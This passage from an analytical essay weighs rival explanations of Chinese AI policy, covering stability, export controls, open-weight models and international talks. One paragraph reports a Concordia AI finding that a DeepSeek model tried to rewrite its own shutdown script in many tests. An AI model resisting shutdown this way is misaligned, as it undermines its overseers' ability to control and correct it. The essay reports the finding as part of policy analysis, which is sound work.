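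The choice of texts therefore probably explains much of this result. Guo and Zhang do not publish a full list of their texts, so readers cannot check how many are content rules. Even a few pages could have a large effect, because the measure gives high scores to small groups of words that keep appearing together. In the American network, "finance" scores 0.401 although it occurs only six times. A fairer test would check whether content still came first without the labelling rules, or compare rules on the same subject in all three places.

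The study is more convincing on the narrower point that governments attach different procedures to the same word. Guo and Zhang also argue that these differences make the systems prohibitively difficult to align, but Chinese, American and Japanese testers broadly agreed about the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, so governments can measure at least some risks in similar ways despite their different vocabularies.

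### Rival explanations

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan explain Chinese AI policy by leaders' confidence in the country's technology and the state of the economy, both of which change over time. Their history for the Carnegie Endowment divides the years since 2017 into four eras.

| Era | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent | Heavy investment, few rules |
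| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | High | Strong rebound | Content rules and action against technology companies |
| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | Low | Weak | Softer rules |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | High | Weak | Faster adoption and more control |

Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, but in their account of the Go-Go Era, the economy grew steadily while officials believed that China was behind in AI. Policy was loose then, which implies that confidence matters more than growth. If so, control should have tightened after DeepSeek's success in 2025 despite the weak economy. It has partly tightened, through the draft export controls and new rules on labels and AI companions.

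Their account is compatible with the stability explanation. Leaders may always want control, and confidence and growth may determine how much of it they think they can impose. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) argued that the party's own controls were the biggest obstacles to its success in AI. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the controls were evidently less of an obstacle than the article argued, perhaps because regulators had already relaxed them.

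Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group thinks that China's leaders gave safety more attention because the country's models were nearing the frontier. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China emphasizes influence, calling the popularity of Chinese open models "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while the United States offers no cheap, open alternatives. DigiChina published both views.

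American export controls could also explain several Chinese positions. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi objected in July 2026 to the "overstretching" of national security. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese companies to serve users and train new models at the same time. Publishing a model's weights lets users run it on their own chips instead.

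Asia Society attributes weak cooperation to how both governments are organised. In each, the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with authority. Diplomats from the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's side of the Geneva talks in 2024. The ministry does not have the technical staff, rank or budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the army. Talks could therefore produce little even if Xi wanted them to succeed.

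### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing of policy shifts | Open-weight models | Outside scrutiny | Jobs in foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and party rule | After scares at home | Early limits | Refusal where political training could show | Raised as a shared risk |
| Confidence and growth | Tighter when both are high | Tighter as confidence rises | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
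| Nearness to the frontier | More safety talk as models improve | More testing before release | More openness, to gain trust | No clear prediction |
| Influence abroad | When markets or forums open up | Continued release | Acceptance of tests that reassure customers | Silence |
| US export controls | After American restrictions | Continued release while chips are scarce | Refusal of checks on chips | No clear prediction |
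| Bureaucratic interest | When the lead agency changes | Depends on the lead agency | Talks with little follow-up | Silence |
| What happened | Softer in 2023, stricter since 2025 | Continued release, with some registration | Methods discussed, few results shared | Silence in the main texts |

The timing partly supports every explanation. The Wuhan dispute came before the job measures, as the stability explanation predicts, but regulators relaxed the draft chatbot rules in 2023 because they feared falling behind.

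Lu's account fits Xi's statements well. Xi spoke of unprecedented risks at a Politburo session in April 2025, three months after R1's release. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a further shift in his speech of 8 July 2026, from the view that AI "might go wrong" to the view that it "is going wrong".

But official concern began earlier than Lu's account suggests. According to MIRI, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) reported, five months before R1, that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities. China's progress toward the AI frontier may explain why safety became prominent, but not why officials took it up.

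Persuasion by experts may explain some of the earlier interest. The Carnegie Endowment calls the creation of CnAISDA a victory for Chinese specialists who had long warned about catastrophic risks, and an example of safety ideas spreading from abroad. Their success shows that safety ideas can reach Chinese institutions from sources other than the party's fear of unrest, though the specialists needed official support and may not have changed leaders' priorities.

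Open-weight models are a harder test for the stability explanation. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its political limits. If the party put control first, it should have restricted such models early, but Chinese companies kept releasing them.

Webster plausibly argues that a retrained chatbot would do little to help a dissident organise a crowd, because people in China have to verify their identity to use the platforms that reach a mass audience, and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. This makes releasing open models compatible with a concern for stability, but only by assuming that officials already feel secure. With that assumption, the stability explanation no longer predicts whether China will restrict these models.

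Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for restrictions. In July, Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) that analysts expected policy to change as Chinese models closed the gap with the frontier. Three months later, the commerce ministry justified its draft export controls partly by citing the danger of AI that writes and modifies malware by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Protecting infrastructure also prevents disorder, but any government would want to protect its infrastructure.

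The draft's details fit Schaefer's account better than an explanation based on fear of dissent. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and excluded technology that is already public. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the models but is not doing so.

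An easing of American chip restrictions could test the export-control explanation. Chinese companies would then have enough chips to serve more customers themselves and less reason to give their models away. If they still published weights, the wish for influence would be the better explanation.

Concern for stability would lead China to avoid outside scrutiny that could reveal political training, but Chinese developers also keep quiet about tests unrelated to politics. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* suggests that limited computing power leaves Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing. That could explain why they run fewer tests, but not why they withhold results they already have, since publishing them requires no extra computing power. Commercial secrecy is a simpler explanation, and it applies to American companies too.

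DeepSeek recently became more open. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026. DeepSeek will approve online use and downloadable release separately, and will compare each new model with the strongest open and closed models. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests run without the provider's safeguards and in 12 percent of those run with them.

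The company probably spent more than a week preparing its policy, so the criticism may not have prompted it. Still, a Chinese organisation was able to publish an alarming result about one of the country's best-known companies. If officials treated all bad news about AI as a threat to order, they would have tried to prevent that. They may tolerate it because a technical report is unlikely to cause protests.

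China's silence abroad about AI's effect on jobs is also hard to explain by concern for stability. If the aims that shape domestic policy also shaped diplomacy, one would expect Chinese officials to raise a fear so prominent at home. Schaefer's account explains the silence better, since warnings about unemployment could put off customers. So does bureaucratic interest, since the labour ministry has no significant part in AI diplomacy. Defenders of the stability explanation could reply that leaders do not want to advertise a weakness, but if China had raised the issue, they could have attributed that to stability too, as a search for allies.

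Bureaucratic interest is also an imperfect explanation, because agencies change their behaviour when leaders change priorities. Sheehan describes a role reversal after ChatGPT. The CAC, once the "bad cop" of technology policy, became more accommodating to companies, while the growth-minded NDRC reportedly began to worry about jobs. An agency's habits and staff affect how it carries out a policy, but the CAC's interest in control did not stop it from relaxing the chatbot rules.

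No single explanation fits the whole record. The stability explanation is weakest on open models and jobs, where its predictions differ most from those of the other explanations. It is much stronger on political content, which the four tests in the table mostly leave out. A desire for influence or chips does not explain why China requires domestic chatbots to pass political tests.

### Whether every government wants stability

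All governments want to prevent riots, mass unemployment and attacks on infrastructure. If stability means only this, it cannot explain how China differs from other countries. Some broader comparisons have the same weakness. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) concludes that China gives more weight to the interests of society and economic competitiveness than the United States and the EU do, but the United States also gives competitiveness considerable weight.

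China's concept of stability is distinctive in including the permanent rule of one party. An elected government can lose office without anyone calling it a breakdown of public order. In China, the ruling party treats even peaceful organised opposition as a threat to stability, and neither the courts nor a rival party can overrule that judgement. Chinese chatbots reflect this difference when they refuse to help with lawful petitions.

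Separating public order from party rule shows which policies need a specifically Chinese explanation. A government that cared only about public order might require labels on deepfakes, restrict hacking tools, slow layoffs and want a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but it would have no reason to ban peaceful criticism of its leaders or treat a foreign chatbot's accurate account of Tiananmen as interference. The aim of protecting party rule therefore explains fewer of China's positions than a general concern for stability does, but it explains those positions better.

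The distinction is less clear for job losses. Chinese officials may protect workers because unemployment is painful, because unemployed people might protest, or because protests might threaten the party. An elected government could adopt the same measures to win votes, so the measures alone are not enough to identify the motive.

### When the same aim points both ways

Concern for stability can lead China to support one safety measure and oppose another, even when both address the same risk from the same model. For example, it gives officials reasons to require tests for dangerous capabilities but keep the results from the public.

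This account of China's mixed behaviour is reasonable, but it could make the stability explanation impossible to disprove. Any agreement China signs can be said to reduce disorder, and any it refuses can be said to threaten the party's control. To test the explanation, its users need to say in advance which measures they expect the party to accept. One possible prediction is that China will accept limits on what criminals and other private groups can do with AI, but resist measures that expose or restrict the state.

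The rule fits Chinese companies' promises to test their models and guard against misuse, and the CAC's objection to the idea of foreign chips that report their location. It fits the Lima statement less well, because in it China accepted a limit on its own armed forces, although the limit required little sacrifice and nobody can check whether China follows it.

Loss of control is the hardest case for the rule. It would threaten the party too, so Chinese leaders should welcome cooperation to prevent it. Xi called for measures against loss of control at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. But Asia Society's report from the same conference found that regulators were still focused mainly on content. Asia Society judged that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support, and expected more from cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical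 weapons. Regulators may think that misuse is a more immediate threat, or they may lack the expertise to deal with loss of control. Neither reason has much to do with how highly the party values stability.
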